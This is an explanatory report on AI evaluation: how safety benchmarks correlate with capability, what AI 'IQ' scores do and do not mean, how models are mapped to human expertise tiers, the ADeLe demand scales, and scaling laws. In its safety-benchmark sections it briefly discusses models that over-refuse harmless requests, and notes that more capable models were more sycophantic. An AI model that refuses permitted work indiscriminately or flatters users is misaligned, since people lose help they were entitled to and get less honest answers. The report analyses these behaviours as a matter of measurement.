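Since the component explains 71% of the variance, a typical capability benchmark in the set has a loading of about 0.84 (the square root of 0.71). ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore correlate with general capability nearly as strongly as an ordinary capability benchmark does. A company could train a larger model, see these scores rise and announce progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The negative figures mean that more capable models were more sycophantic and did worse on MACHIAVELLI.

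How closely two scores correlate can depend as much on the formulas used to compute them as on the topics they cover. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while calibration error correlated at only 0.20.

These correlations probably overstate the overlap among models of similar capability, because the sample ranged from a model with half a billion parameters to some of the strongest open models of 2024. A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. A more capable model may score higher on an ethics benchmark because it knows more about ethics, but the higher score doesn't show that anyone has done extra work on safety.

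In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked at how safety benchmarks relate to each other. They collected answers from 192 models on eight benchmarks, fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, and ran a factor analysis on the ability estimates for the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They chose three factors and named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

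A single safety score would be misleading because a model that refuses more requests of every kind does better on some safety benchmarks and worse on others. Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous. Averaging all eight benchmarks would hide this tradeoff and reward indiscriminate refusal, because more of them test refusal than over-refusal.

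The evidence for the third factor is weaker. It rests on two of the eight benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, and AdvBench is an ordinary test of refusing harmful requests. These are also the only two that researchers score by searching the answer for set phrases, so the factor might reflect that scoring method instead of a separate ability. One version of parallel analysis kept only two factors.

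The same fit can be used to shorten tests. About ten adaptively chosen items estimated a model's full score on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or OR-Bench-Hard with 18–34% less error than ten random items, and the estimated ranking of models had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.94 with the full ranking. Adaptive selection helps most on very short tests. With 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

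### When one number is enough

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same type, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different types. If scores roughly follow bell curves, the better of two models on one benchmark is also better on the other about 75% of the time at a correlation of 0.68, and about 80% of the time at 0.79. These percentages apply to two models picked at random, not to two with similar overall scores.

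A single number is therefore good enough to track progress over several years or to place a new model roughly among older ones. The ECI has a median rank correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, partly because it is calculated from them. The lowest correlation is 0.46, so the index is a poor guide to performance on at least one benchmark.

Someone choosing a model for a particular job needs more than a single general score. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. A hospital that wants to read scans, for example, should look at results on medical images, even if another model leads the index by five points. Predicting scores on specific benchmarks can also require more than one dimension, and the best-known observational scaling laws use three components. For safety, any single score requires a judgment about how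 bad it is to refuse a harmless request compared with answering a harmful one, and factor analysis can't provide that judgment.

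## What does an IQ-style score tell us about an AI system?

IQ is the best-known single number for mental ability, and several projects now publish IQs for AI models. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a person's score on one set of puzzles gives some information about other kinds of thinking. IQ is also norm-referenced, meaning it gives a test-taker's position within a population.

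### How test makers calculate an IQ

*The Science of IQ Testing*, an explanatory web page, describes the usual conversion. In outline, a test maker does the following:

1. Count the correct answers, which gives the raw score.
2. Find the share of a large sample of people of the same age who scored lower.
3. Find the point on a normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same share below it, and measure its distance from the middle in standard deviations.
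4. Multiply that distance by 15 and add 100.

| Share of age group with a lower score | Standard deviations from the middle | IQ |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | −1 | 85 |
| 50% | 0 | 100 |
| 84% | 1 | 115 |
| 98% | 2 | 130 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 145 |

The IQ scale's mean of 100, standard deviation of 15 and bell shape are all conventions. Going from 100 to 115 means overtaking 34% of the population, going from 115 to 130 another 14%, and going from 130 to 145 about 2%. The number of extra correct answers needed for each step also varies, so 15-point steps are equal only on the curve that the test makers chose.

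The score also has meaning only relative to a reference population. An eight-year-old and a forty-year-old with the same raw score have very different IQs. Publishers re-norm their tests every 10 to 20 years, which resets the average to 100 even if people have become better at the puzzles. An AI model has no age group, so anyone who gives it an IQ has to choose whom to compare it with.

People use "AI IQ" for three things: a model's score on a test written for people, a ranking of models against each other in numbers that look like IQs, and a position on an AI capability scale that also includes groups of people.

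### Models that take human tests

The website TrackingAI tests models on two sets of IQ puzzles: a public test from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, the high-IQ society, and an unpublished set that models are less likely to have seen in training. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 136 on the unpublished set, according to ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026). They were the first language models to pass 130 on it, and Claude Fable 5 followed with 130. On human norms, a score of 136 is higher than about 99% of people's scores.

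Mensa Norway's *IQ Test* describes the public test as 35 visual puzzles with a 25-minute time limit and a score range of 85 to 145. Two models reached 145 in April 2026, so the test can no longer distinguish between the best models. Each puzzle is worth nearly two points on average, so the four-point gap between first and third place could be a difference of two puzzles.

The format of the puzzles matters far more than that. TrackingAI shows the original pictures to some versions of a model and gives others a description in words, according to Bug's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026). These scores come from the April results in Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?* (2026):

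| Model | Puzzles in words | Puzzles as pictures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 73 | 145 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 133 | 139 |
| Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 145 | 133 |
| GPT-5.3 | 136 | 109 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 130 | 82 |

GPT-5.4 Pro scores either near the bottom of the human range or at the top of the test, depending on whether it receives the patterns as images or as descriptions in words. These are different tests, because whoever writes the descriptions has already done the visual part of the task. TrackingAI also seems to use its own conversion for low scores, since 73 and 82 are below the lowest score that Mensa Norway reports.

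In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave six models from 2024 or earlier an adapted version of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a long test with several parts that clinical psychologists use. Trained psychologists scored the answers. The models scored at or above the 98th percentile of people on verbal comprehension and working memory, but all except one scored below the 1st percentile on perceptual reasoning, which uses pictures. The exception, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 145 on verbal comprehension and 81 on perceptual reasoning, so the average of the two, 113, would describe neither ability.

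These models have no full IQ score because the Wechsler total requires a processing speed score, as *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024) notes, and the researchers left out the tests that require hand movements. Some of the tests they kept may also measure something different in a model than in a person. In the digit-span test, a person hears a string of numbers and has to hold them in mind, but a model can still access them in its prompt as it answers.

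A study at the University of California, Irvine, used an IQ test from 1996 and found a smaller gap between text and visual scores. Petrova (2026), in *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests*, reports that the strongest of the 18 models tested had an estimated IQ of about 125 on text questions and 103 on visual ones. Every model scored 0% on counting shapes hidden in a larger pattern.

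These clinical and university results no longer describe the best models. GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 145 on puzzles given as pictures shows that some models now solve visual pattern puzzles very well. This is evidence against the suggestion by Galatzer-Levy and colleagues that the weakness may be built into the models' architecture, at least for this type of puzzle. But their newer tests still show slow progress on noticing what is missing from a picture.

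### Scores that compare models with each other

Models scored at the top or bottom of so many Wechsler tests that Galatzer-Levy and colleagues built a harder set, the AIQ Benchmark, normed on AI models. It has 428 items in nine subtests. Its memory items use sequences of up to 1,600 characters, while the human versions stop at eight or nine. Across all the subtests, Gemini 3.1 Pro had more than 50 times the odds of a correct answer that Gemini 1.5 Flash had. On an item that the older model solves half the time, the newer one would succeed about 98% of the time.

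Two subtests used the same algebra, one describing balanced scales in words and the other showing them in pictures. The Gemini models nearly mastered the written version, while progress on the pictures was much slower. As with the Mensa puzzles, a model's "reasoning" score depends on how the problem is presented.

AI IQ, a website by the entrepreneur Ryan Shea, estimates models' IQs from their scores on 12 AI benchmarks rather than from a human test. According to VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026), it converts the scores into IQs using curves that Shea calibrated by hand, then averages four areas: abstract reasoning, mathematics, programming and academic knowledge. Benchmarks that are easier or more prone to leaks have lower maximum IQs. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest score, at about 136.

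AI IQ's 136 has little in common with the 136 that TrackingAI gives GPT-5.6. AI IQ's figure depends on a judgment about which IQ each benchmark score corresponds to, because no representative sample of people has taken its 12 benchmarks. According to *AI benchmarking site maps LLMs on a human IQ scale*, AI IQ's site describes human IQ as a metaphor. The Epoch Capabilities Index also produces numbers that look like IQs but aren't based on human test results.

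### How close to a well-educated adult?

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compare models with a well-educated adult instead of ranking them. They define artificial general intelligence as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as that adult's. Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human mental abilities strongly supported by a century of test data. They tested models on each ability, using the kinds of tests that psychologists give people.

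The result is an AGI Score from 0% to 100%, with ten abilities worth 10 points each. GPT-4 got 27%. It earned 8 points on its best ability, general knowledge, and none on four others. The score means that GPT-4 meets 27% of a checklist that weights the ten abilities equally, not that it outperforms 27% of adults or is 27% as intelligent as an adult.

Adding up the points lets strengths make up for weaknesses. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the ordinary average with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, so one very low score sharply lowers the result. Within general knowledge, GPT-4 scored 100% on four topics and 0% on culture, which gives an ordinary average of 80% and a reported geometric mean of 6.3%.

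The 6.3% depends on an arbitrary choice of what to substitute for a zero score. A geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero, and the published figure matches what you get by replacing the zero with 0.0001. Replacing it with 1 would give about 40%. The criticism of averaging is fair, but this correction is too sensitive to the substituted value to be much use where models score zero.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates the definition highly for its tested theory of abilities and its clearly stated comparison group. But the definition leaves unclear whether an AGI would have to act on its own as well as perform well on prompted tests. The OECD's coarser scheme rates AI on nine abilities from human psychology, each on a five-level scale that ends at human equivalence. It placed the AI systems of the time between levels 2 and 3.

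### Human groups on the capability index

The capability scale of Ho and colleagues ranks models but doesn't show how they compare with people. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* describes how researchers added people to the scale by treating groups of them as extra models in the fit. They collected published human scores on the same benchmarks, sorted the test-takers into tiers, and estimated each tier's capability as they would a model's.

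| Tier | Estimated capability | When the best models passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | not yet, as of March 2026 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | forecast for October 2027 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro matches the domain experts in capability. GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, has a capability of 2.81. The forecast extends a straight line through the best models and has a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

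The human data are sparse, with two to four scores for most groups. The "top performer" tier consists of a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who was tested on a set of competition problems, and a top GeoBench player. Both scored 90%. The skilled generalists' score on the competition problems comes from one computer science student. The interval around the forecast can't account for how a different student or medallist would have scored.

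One reader objected that the dates can't be right in any ordinary sense, since average people, generalists and experts all still have jobs. Laura Domenech, a research fellow at the lab, replied that real experts took these tests under time limits and did worse than the leading models. The claim covers only short technical problems with definite answers. This supports the measurement, but the tier names still suggest that the models match these groups more broadly.

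### Items that are easy for people and hard for models

The lab got these tiers only after removing 8 of the 38 benchmarks. With all 38, the average human ranked above the domain experts. Psychometricians call the cause differential item functioning, which means that an item is harder for one group than for another group of the same ability.

| | Shape puzzle | Chemistry question |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 88% | 27% |
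| Model | 27% | 88% |

The shape puzzle is 3 steps easier than the chemistry question for the person and 3 steps harder for the model, measured in log-odds. A single scale has to use the same difference in difficulty for both test-takers. The best compromise gives both items the same difficulty and both test-takers the same ability, so it predicts a 62% chance of success in all four cells. Each prediction is off by about 26 or 35 percentage points.

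Adding more shape puzzles to the test would put the person ahead, and adding more chemistry would put the model ahead. When the relative difficulty of items differs like this between people and models, the choice of items determines who ranks as more able. This problem wouldn't arise if every item were one step harder for models than for people, because the fit would correctly place models one step lower in ability.

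The real data show the same reversal. Most of the average human's scores came from common-sense tests that AI had struggled with, so the fit gave the average human a high ability estimate. On VPCT, for example, a visual physics test that models found hard, three volunteers got every item right. The skilled generalists' scores came mostly from hard science tests. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, highly educated people from other fields got 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing. When the researchers filled some gaps with estimated scores, most of the expert groups moved back above the average human, but the average human's estimate was still too high.

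Test publishers either remove such items or give them a separate difficulty for each group. The lab removed them, which makes the tiers line up but also excludes many tasks on which people beat models. Its dates for models passing each tier are therefore earlier than they would be with a fuller set of human skills.

### Four scales instead of one

In late August 2026, the lab replaced the single capability with four, using multidimensional item response theory and a Bayesian fit. All the benchmarks went back in, and each one had its own mixture of the four abilities. The researchers named the abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

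- **Fluid intelligence:** abstract and visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and VPCT.
- **Scientific knowledge and reasoning:** GPQA, FrontierMath, and tests of hazardous chemistry and biology.
- **Agentic capabilities:** long tasks such as repairing software or doing freelance projects.
- **Legacy question answering:** older tests that the best models had nearly saturated.

Only 6% of the possible scores existed, about six for each test-taker, and repeated runs of the fit produced different sets of abilities. To stabilise it, the researchers assumed that experts were at least as good as generalists, and generalists at least as good as average people, on all four abilities. They also assumed that newer releases in a product line were likely to improve on older ones, unless the data strongly indicated otherwise. With both assumptions, all ten runs agreed on the four abilities. The fit predicted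 left-out scores much better than the one-ability version did.

The researchers extended the recent trend to estimate when models would pass the human tiers. Six of the ten runs agreed on these results:

| Ability | The best models in August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | above average humans, around skilled generalists | domain experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
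| Scientific knowledge | probably above every human tier | already passed |
| Agentic capabilities | about level with skilled generalists | committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Legacy question answering | below people | none |

The last row mostly reflects missing data, because the benchmarks that define this ability most clearly have no results from models released after mid-2024. The scientific result is well supported, since the best model scores 95% on GPQA Diamond and specialists score 81%. But every model since 2023 is above the human baselines on scientific ability, including some that nobody would call better scientists than someone with a PhD. The score seems to measure mostly how much a test-taker can recall across a field, which favors a system trained on the scientific literature.

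The other four runs fit the scores equally well but place the human tiers an average of 2.71 units lower on agentic capabilities. That is a large shift, since the forecasts use only models whose ability is known to within about 0.33 units. In these runs, models will soon pass every human tier on agentic work but are still below average humans on fluid intelligence. The data can't show which version is right, because the human tiers for agentic work depend on a handful of measurements. Even within the six runs that agree, the 95% intervals around most of the dates span several more years.

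The rule that experts beat generalists on every ability was also an assumption, so the fit could not have produced the opposite result. The assumption is plausible for chemistry but less obviously so for visual puzzles, where a chemist has no particular advantage.

### Should anyone give human tests to AI?

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, argue for using the methods of psychological testing to evaluate AI. They propose measuring the underlying abilities that many tasks draw on, such as spatial reasoning, because people use general-purpose models for tasks that no benchmark anticipated. In humans, measures of cognitive ability predict school grades, and measures of personality predict job satisfaction. Testers would identify the abilities that explain AI performance, write test items for them, and check that the scores are stable and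 predict something useful.

Despite its title, the paper by Wang and colleagues does not defend giving models an IQ test. They warn that reversing the order of questions, which hardly affects people, can change a model's answers to a personality questionnaire. They also say that processing speed, a sign of intelligence in people, may not indicate intelligence in AI, since small models are usually faster than large ones.

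Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, go further. They compare a model's score on a human test to the reading from a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm. The device may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. Before comparing people and models, they require measurement invariance, which means that a person and a model with the same level of a trait have the same chance of giving each answer:

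P(answer | trait level, group) = P(answer | trait level)

Differential item functioning means that this rule fails for a single item. Their example is the personality item "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". Among 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait explained 36% of the variation in answers. Across 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained about 6%.

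This evidence is weaker for IQ tests than for personality tests, because IQ puzzles have right answers and don't rely on self-description. The 100 runs also came from one model with randomness switched on, so they may differ only by chance, whereas the 470 people differ in lasting ways. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable.

Sühr and colleagues argue that rankings carry over between tests only for models trained on the same data, so a model that beats people on one test may lose to them on the next. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Wechsler scores of 145 and 81 are consistent with this. Defenders of the IQ trackers could still say that a score of 136 means only that a model solves puzzles most people can't, which is true whatever is going on inside it. Sühr and colleagues agree that such comparisons can be informative and that benchmarks are good at ranking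 models.

Wang and colleagues would address the problem by checking each item for differential functioning between people and models, and by adapting human concepts where they don't fit. For instance, a definition of emotional intelligence for AI could leave out awareness of one's own emotions. Sühr and colleagues want new traits based on how models actually differ. Both papers acknowledge that this is difficult because a norm needs a population, and nobody has settled whether a fine-tuned copy of a model counts as a new individual. For a direct comparison with people, the item-by-item approach seems more practical, as long as the items that fail the check are reported separately rather than dropped.

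### Leaked items and changed prompts

Some models score too high on human tests because the questions were in their training data. In 2025, GPT-4o scored 95 on the public Mensa test and 64 on TrackingAI's unpublished one, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. Leaked questions could explain the 31-point gap, but the unpublished test may simply be harder for models. Wang and colleagues recommend continually replacing the questions and using item response theory to keep the scores comparable.

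New items in the usual wording won't reveal that a model has learned a shortcut that works only on that wording. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, concludes that models often fail on slightly modified versions of reasoning tasks they had seemed to master. Humanity's First Exam, from Google DeepMind, now tests for this with simple questions, repeated tries and small variations (Levytam, 2026, *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*).

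Prompts raise a further problem, because a human IQ test has fixed instructions but there is no agreed prompt for testing a model. Wang and colleagues distinguish two effects of changing the prompt. Rewording a question may change scores at random, which makes them less reliable. Telling the model to play a character may shift scores consistently in one direction, which suggests that the test is also measuring a second trait. In the Irvine study, Microsoft's Bing Chat had three modes that ran on the same model with different hidden instructions. The creative mode scored an IQ of up to 132, and the balanced mode scored lowest.

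## Can a scale be built from what tasks demand?

A scale can be built by describing in words what a task at each level requires, then reading each task and assigning it a level. Education researchers have long rated exam questions this way. By contrast, a fitted index estimates a task's difficulty from which models solve it, and a norm-referenced score such as IQ depends on who else took the test, so both can shift when the test-takers change.

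The most developed version for AI comes from Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, whose *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* appeared in *Nature* in 2026, about a year after the preprint. They call their collection of rated test items ADeLe, for annotated demand levels.

### Eighteen rubrics

Zhou and colleagues use 18 scales. Eleven cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people think. Five cover everyday knowledge and knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences.

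The last two scales cover things that make an item harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks, where a model could have memorised it. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need to complete the item. Ten easy sums marked all-or-nothing are harder to get right than one, but require no more mathematical skill.

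A separate figure, unguessability, is the chance of being wrong when guessing, which is 75% for a four-option question.

Each scale has a rubric that describes six levels, from 0 to 5+, with three examples per level. These are some of the examples for two of the scales:

| Level | Learning and abstraction | Critical thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | recalling the name of Abraham Lincoln's father | recognising a familiar face in a photo |
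| 1 | continuing the sequence a, c, e, g | matching "big" with "large" |
| 2 | inferring from context what "brolly" means | giving change in the fewest coins |
| 3 | working out tactics for Chinese chess from experience of chess | explaining how bias in a news article affects its message |
| 4 | finding which wordings in text messages predict quick replies | designing a fair comparison of two ways to teach maths |
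| 5+ | designing a new electronic instrument from blueprints of other devices | weighing a complex court case while allowing for one's own biases |

GPT-4o then read 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and rated each one on every scale, which produced 289,944 ratings.

### From a success curve to an ability

Fifteen models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek answered the items. To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues keep only the items on which no other demand has a higher level than natural science. They compute the model's success rate at each level of natural science demand and fit a falling logistic curve. The model's ability is the level where the curve crosses 50%.

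For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 3,785 items passed the filter, and its estimated ability was 4.3. The model should therefore solve most natural-science items at level 3 and fewer than half at level 5. Repeating this for all 18 scales gives an ability profile.

The fit includes one invented data point, a success rate of 0% at level 20, which carries half of the total weight. This point has little effect on the ability estimate for a model whose success rate drops to near zero by level 5. Strong models still solve many level-5 items, so their estimated abilities can exceed 5, and those estimates depend heavily on the invented point.

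### One item from rubric to prediction

The table shows GPT-4o's ratings for a question about a 58-year-old man, taken from MedCalcBench, a set of medical calculations. It also gives the chance that an imaginary model with an ability of 4 on every scale would succeed on each demand, using a logistic curve with a slope of 1.

| Demand | Level | Chance of meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| Applied science | 5 | 27% |
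| Natural science | 4 | 50% |
| Verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, atypicality | 3 | 73% |
| Attention, finding relevant information, critical thinking, quantitative reasoning, formal science, volume | 2 | 88% |
| Verbal expression, knowing what one knows | 1 | 95% |
| The other five | 0 | 98% |

The simplest predictor that Zhou and colleagues tested combines these 18 chances with the chance *g* of guessing correctly:

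predicted success = [ (*p*₁^r + … + *p*₁₈^r + *g*^r) / 19 ]^(1/r)

The best results came with *r* = 0.25, which gives low values more influence than an ordinary average would. If nobody could guess the answer, *g* is 0 and the formula predicts a 66% chance of success.

That prediction looks too high, since the model has only a 27% chance of meeting the demand for applied science. Raising the model's applied-science ability from 4 to 6 increases the prediction only to 69%, because that scale is one of 19 terms in the formula. The formula also never predicts more than 81% for an item that can't be answered by guessing, however able the model is. It ranks items reasonably well by how likely the model is to succeed, but its predictions were off by about 11 percentage points on average.

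### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The main predictor is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts items by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the demand for logical reasoning is above 3. Zhou and colleagues trained one forest per model on the 18 demand levels and the unguessability figure. They compared these forests with two predictors that use the question's text. One is a forest that uses the average of the question's word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words), and the other is a fine-tuned language model, Llama 3.1 8B.

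The table gives the chance that a predictor rates an item the model got right above one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.50. The averages give more weight to stronger models.

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| One difficulty rating by GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

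For the "new" columns, the researchers withheld whole tasks or whole benchmarks from training. The demand levels do better than the fine-tuned model on this unfamiliar material but only match it on familiar tasks. The forest that uses them trains in four seconds on a laptop, while the fine-tuning took about 300 hours on a graphics processor. Their predicted success rates are also more accurate, with an average error on new benchmarks of about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model.

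To check how much the 18 scales add, the last row uses a single input, GPT-4o's rating of a question's difficulty from 1 to 5. On new benchmarks, that rating gives about four-fifths of the demand levels' advantage over a coin toss. A forest with only six of the 19 inputs scores 0.74, almost the same as the full set. Most of the predictive power therefore comes from knowing roughly how hard an item is, and the main reason to keep all 18 scales is their value for explanation.

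Prediction is also weakest for reasoning models, the type that now matters most. For OpenAI's o1, the prediction score falls from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, about the same as the fine-tuned model's 0.70. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of this to a shortage of very hard items. That is plausible, but confirming it would require adding such items.

### What a fitted index lacks

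An ability of 4.3 in natural science means the same thing when stronger models arrive, because the estimate uses only one model's answers and the levels come from the rubric. It also depends much less than a percentage does on the mix of items. Llama 3.1 405B, whose ability is 4.3, got 62% of the natural-science items right. Zhou and colleagues calculate that repeating the 699 level-5 items 500 times in the test would lower its score to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

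The rubrics also place a new item on the scale before any model has attempted it. Item response theory can't do that, because it estimates an item's difficulty from test-takers' answers.

Demand scales can also explain why a model fails. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the item demands more than its ability on the second scale. Zhou and colleagues use this kind of comparison to sort out conflicting claims about whether language models can reason. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, and 13.3% on the hard half. Most reasoning demands in the easy half are around level 3, and more of those in the hard half are at level 4. The model's ability is close to these levels, so a modest rise in demand causes a large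 fall in its score.

Another olympiad benchmark, RIMO, has one version that requires a numerical answer and one that requires a proof. The RIMO paper attributes the lower scores on proofs to weak mathematical reasoning. According to the demand ratings, however, the proofs require only slightly more reasoning but noticeably more comprehension and written expression. The two versions also use different grading. The ratings don't prove that writing caused the drop, but they suggest an alternative explanation that percentage scores alone would not show.

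### Relying on an AI to rate the items

The scales are stable only if the ratings are, and the ratings come from one version of GPT-4o. To check them, five of the co-authors rated 50 items per scale, with three people rating each item, and then discussed their larger disagreements. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than random ratings, GPT-4o scored 0.86 on average against the ratings the people settled on, compared with 0.83 among the people before the discussion. On a scale with six levels, 0.86 corresponds to a typical gap of nearly one level between GPT-4o's rating and the agreed one.

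Zhou and colleagues found items that GPT-4o had rated at least two levels higher than the human raters had, but none that it had rated at least two levels lower. For example, on a multiple-choice question about the results of fertilisation, the human raters put the demand for applied science at 0 and GPT-4o put it at 4.

GPT-4o, which rated the items, was also one of the 15 models under test, and its successes were the easiest to predict. It was still the most predictable model when the researchers had DeepSeek-V3 rate the items instead, which suggests that the result did not come from GPT-4o rating items as hard when it would fail them itself. Accuracy on new benchmarks barely changed with DeepSeek-V3's ratings (0.74 instead of 0.75), but fell to 0.71 with ratings from Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model.

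Other researchers have started to use such ratings. *Scales++* (2025) uses GPT-4o's ratings on 16 of the scales to choose smaller test sets.

### How far apart the levels are

Zhou and colleagues tie the levels to human populations so that level 4 in logic is comparable to level 4 in history. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(*l* − 1) can solve an item at level *l*. That means nearly everyone at level 1, one in 10 at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. They based the rule on education statistics for the knowledge scales, then extended it to the others.

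The examples in the rubrics don't fit this rule well. Giving change in the fewest coins is a level-2 task for critical thinking, but far more than one adult in ten can do it. The link to populations would need to be tested on random samples of people. Until then, the levels give a careful ordering but only a rough idea of the spacing between them.

Zhou and colleagues intend a ratio scale, on which an item at level 6 has twice the demand of one at level 3. They take this to mean that the log-odds of success halve when the level doubles. But the logistic curve they fit lowers the log-odds by a fixed amount per level. For example, with a slope of 1, a model of ability 4 has log-odds of 3 at level 1, 2 at level 2 and 0 at level 4, so neither doubling of the level halves the log-odds.

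### Demands the rubrics omit

ADeLe covers only text, with no scales for vision, navigation or robotics, and few of its items require an agent to act over many steps. Some of the demands it does include are rare in the benchmarks. The curves for working out what other people think are based on only about 300 items, so the finding that reasoning models do this better needs more evidence.

The top of the scale is a more urgent problem, because the strongest model in the study, o1, dates from December 2024. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric, from 5 to 10+, for items rated 5+ on the first, which would keep old ratings valid. It is unknown whether people or AI annotators can reliably tell a level 7 from a level 8.

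The scales also measure only what a model can do, not what it tends to do. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a forum post by one of the co-authors, suggests extending the method to these tendencies for use in safety testing. This would be harder than adding another ability, because more of a trait such as caution isn't always better.

### The OECD's five levels

The OECD's 2025 AI capability indicators also define levels by content, and they include vision and the handling of physical objects, which ADeLe leaves out. Their levels describe what AI systems as a whole can do, so they are easier for a policymaker to read than 18 fitted curves and suit broad questions, such as whether robots lag behind chatbots. But they don't rate individual tasks, so they can't predict whether a given model will solve a given problem, which matters when choosing a model for a specific job. Two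 systems that both reach human level on an ability would also get the same rating, however much they differ.

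## How do observational scaling laws work?

An observational scaling law predicts a model's score on one task from its scores on other benchmarks. Researchers fit the law to results from existing models, so they don't have to train new ones. Observational scaling laws grew out of compute scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its training compute.

### Loss and training compute

Language models learn by predicting the next token of a text. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text outside its training data, so lower is better. As developers add compute, the loss falls along a curve that the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes in this form:

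loss = floor + *A* × *C*^(−*r*)

Here *C* is the training compute, and researchers fit the floor, *A* and *r* to data. The exponent *r* is small in many experiments. If it were 0.1, ten times as much compute would remove about 21% of the loss above the floor, and a hundred times as much would remove about 37%. Every tenfold increase shrinks that excess by the same proportion, so a graph of the excess against compute is close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Developers extend the line to predict the loss of a model that would be too expensive to train as an experiment.

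*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which a developer trains several smaller models with the same architecture and the same kind of data, fits the formula to their losses, and uses it to predict the loss of the large one. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Llama 2 7B has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so it took about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOPs.

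### From loss to benchmark scores

A model's loss doesn't reveal directly how many maths problems it can solve, and a percentage score has a floor and a ceiling that the power law above lacks. Researchers therefore put the logarithm of compute through the logistic curve:

score = σ(*w* × log *C* + *b*)

In Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), David Owen tested this kind of curve on 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, covering a 100,000-fold range of compute. Overall scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, followed an S-shape fairly well. When Owen extended the curve to models with about ten times as much compute, its predictions were off by 6 percentage points on average. Scores on single tasks were much less regular.

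The formula is the two-parameter model from item response theory, with log compute in place of ability. The benchmark's difficulty is then the log of the compute at which a model scores 50%, and *w* is the slope.

Later work supports the S-shape when the training recipe stays fixed. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) ran 130 training experiments at Apple and tested the models on 12 benchmarks. Their slightly different S-shaped formula predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times more compute to within about 2 points on average. However, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that performance levels off with scale on some tasks and gets worse on others, and argues that no simple formula fits them all.

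### Why one curve does not fit every family

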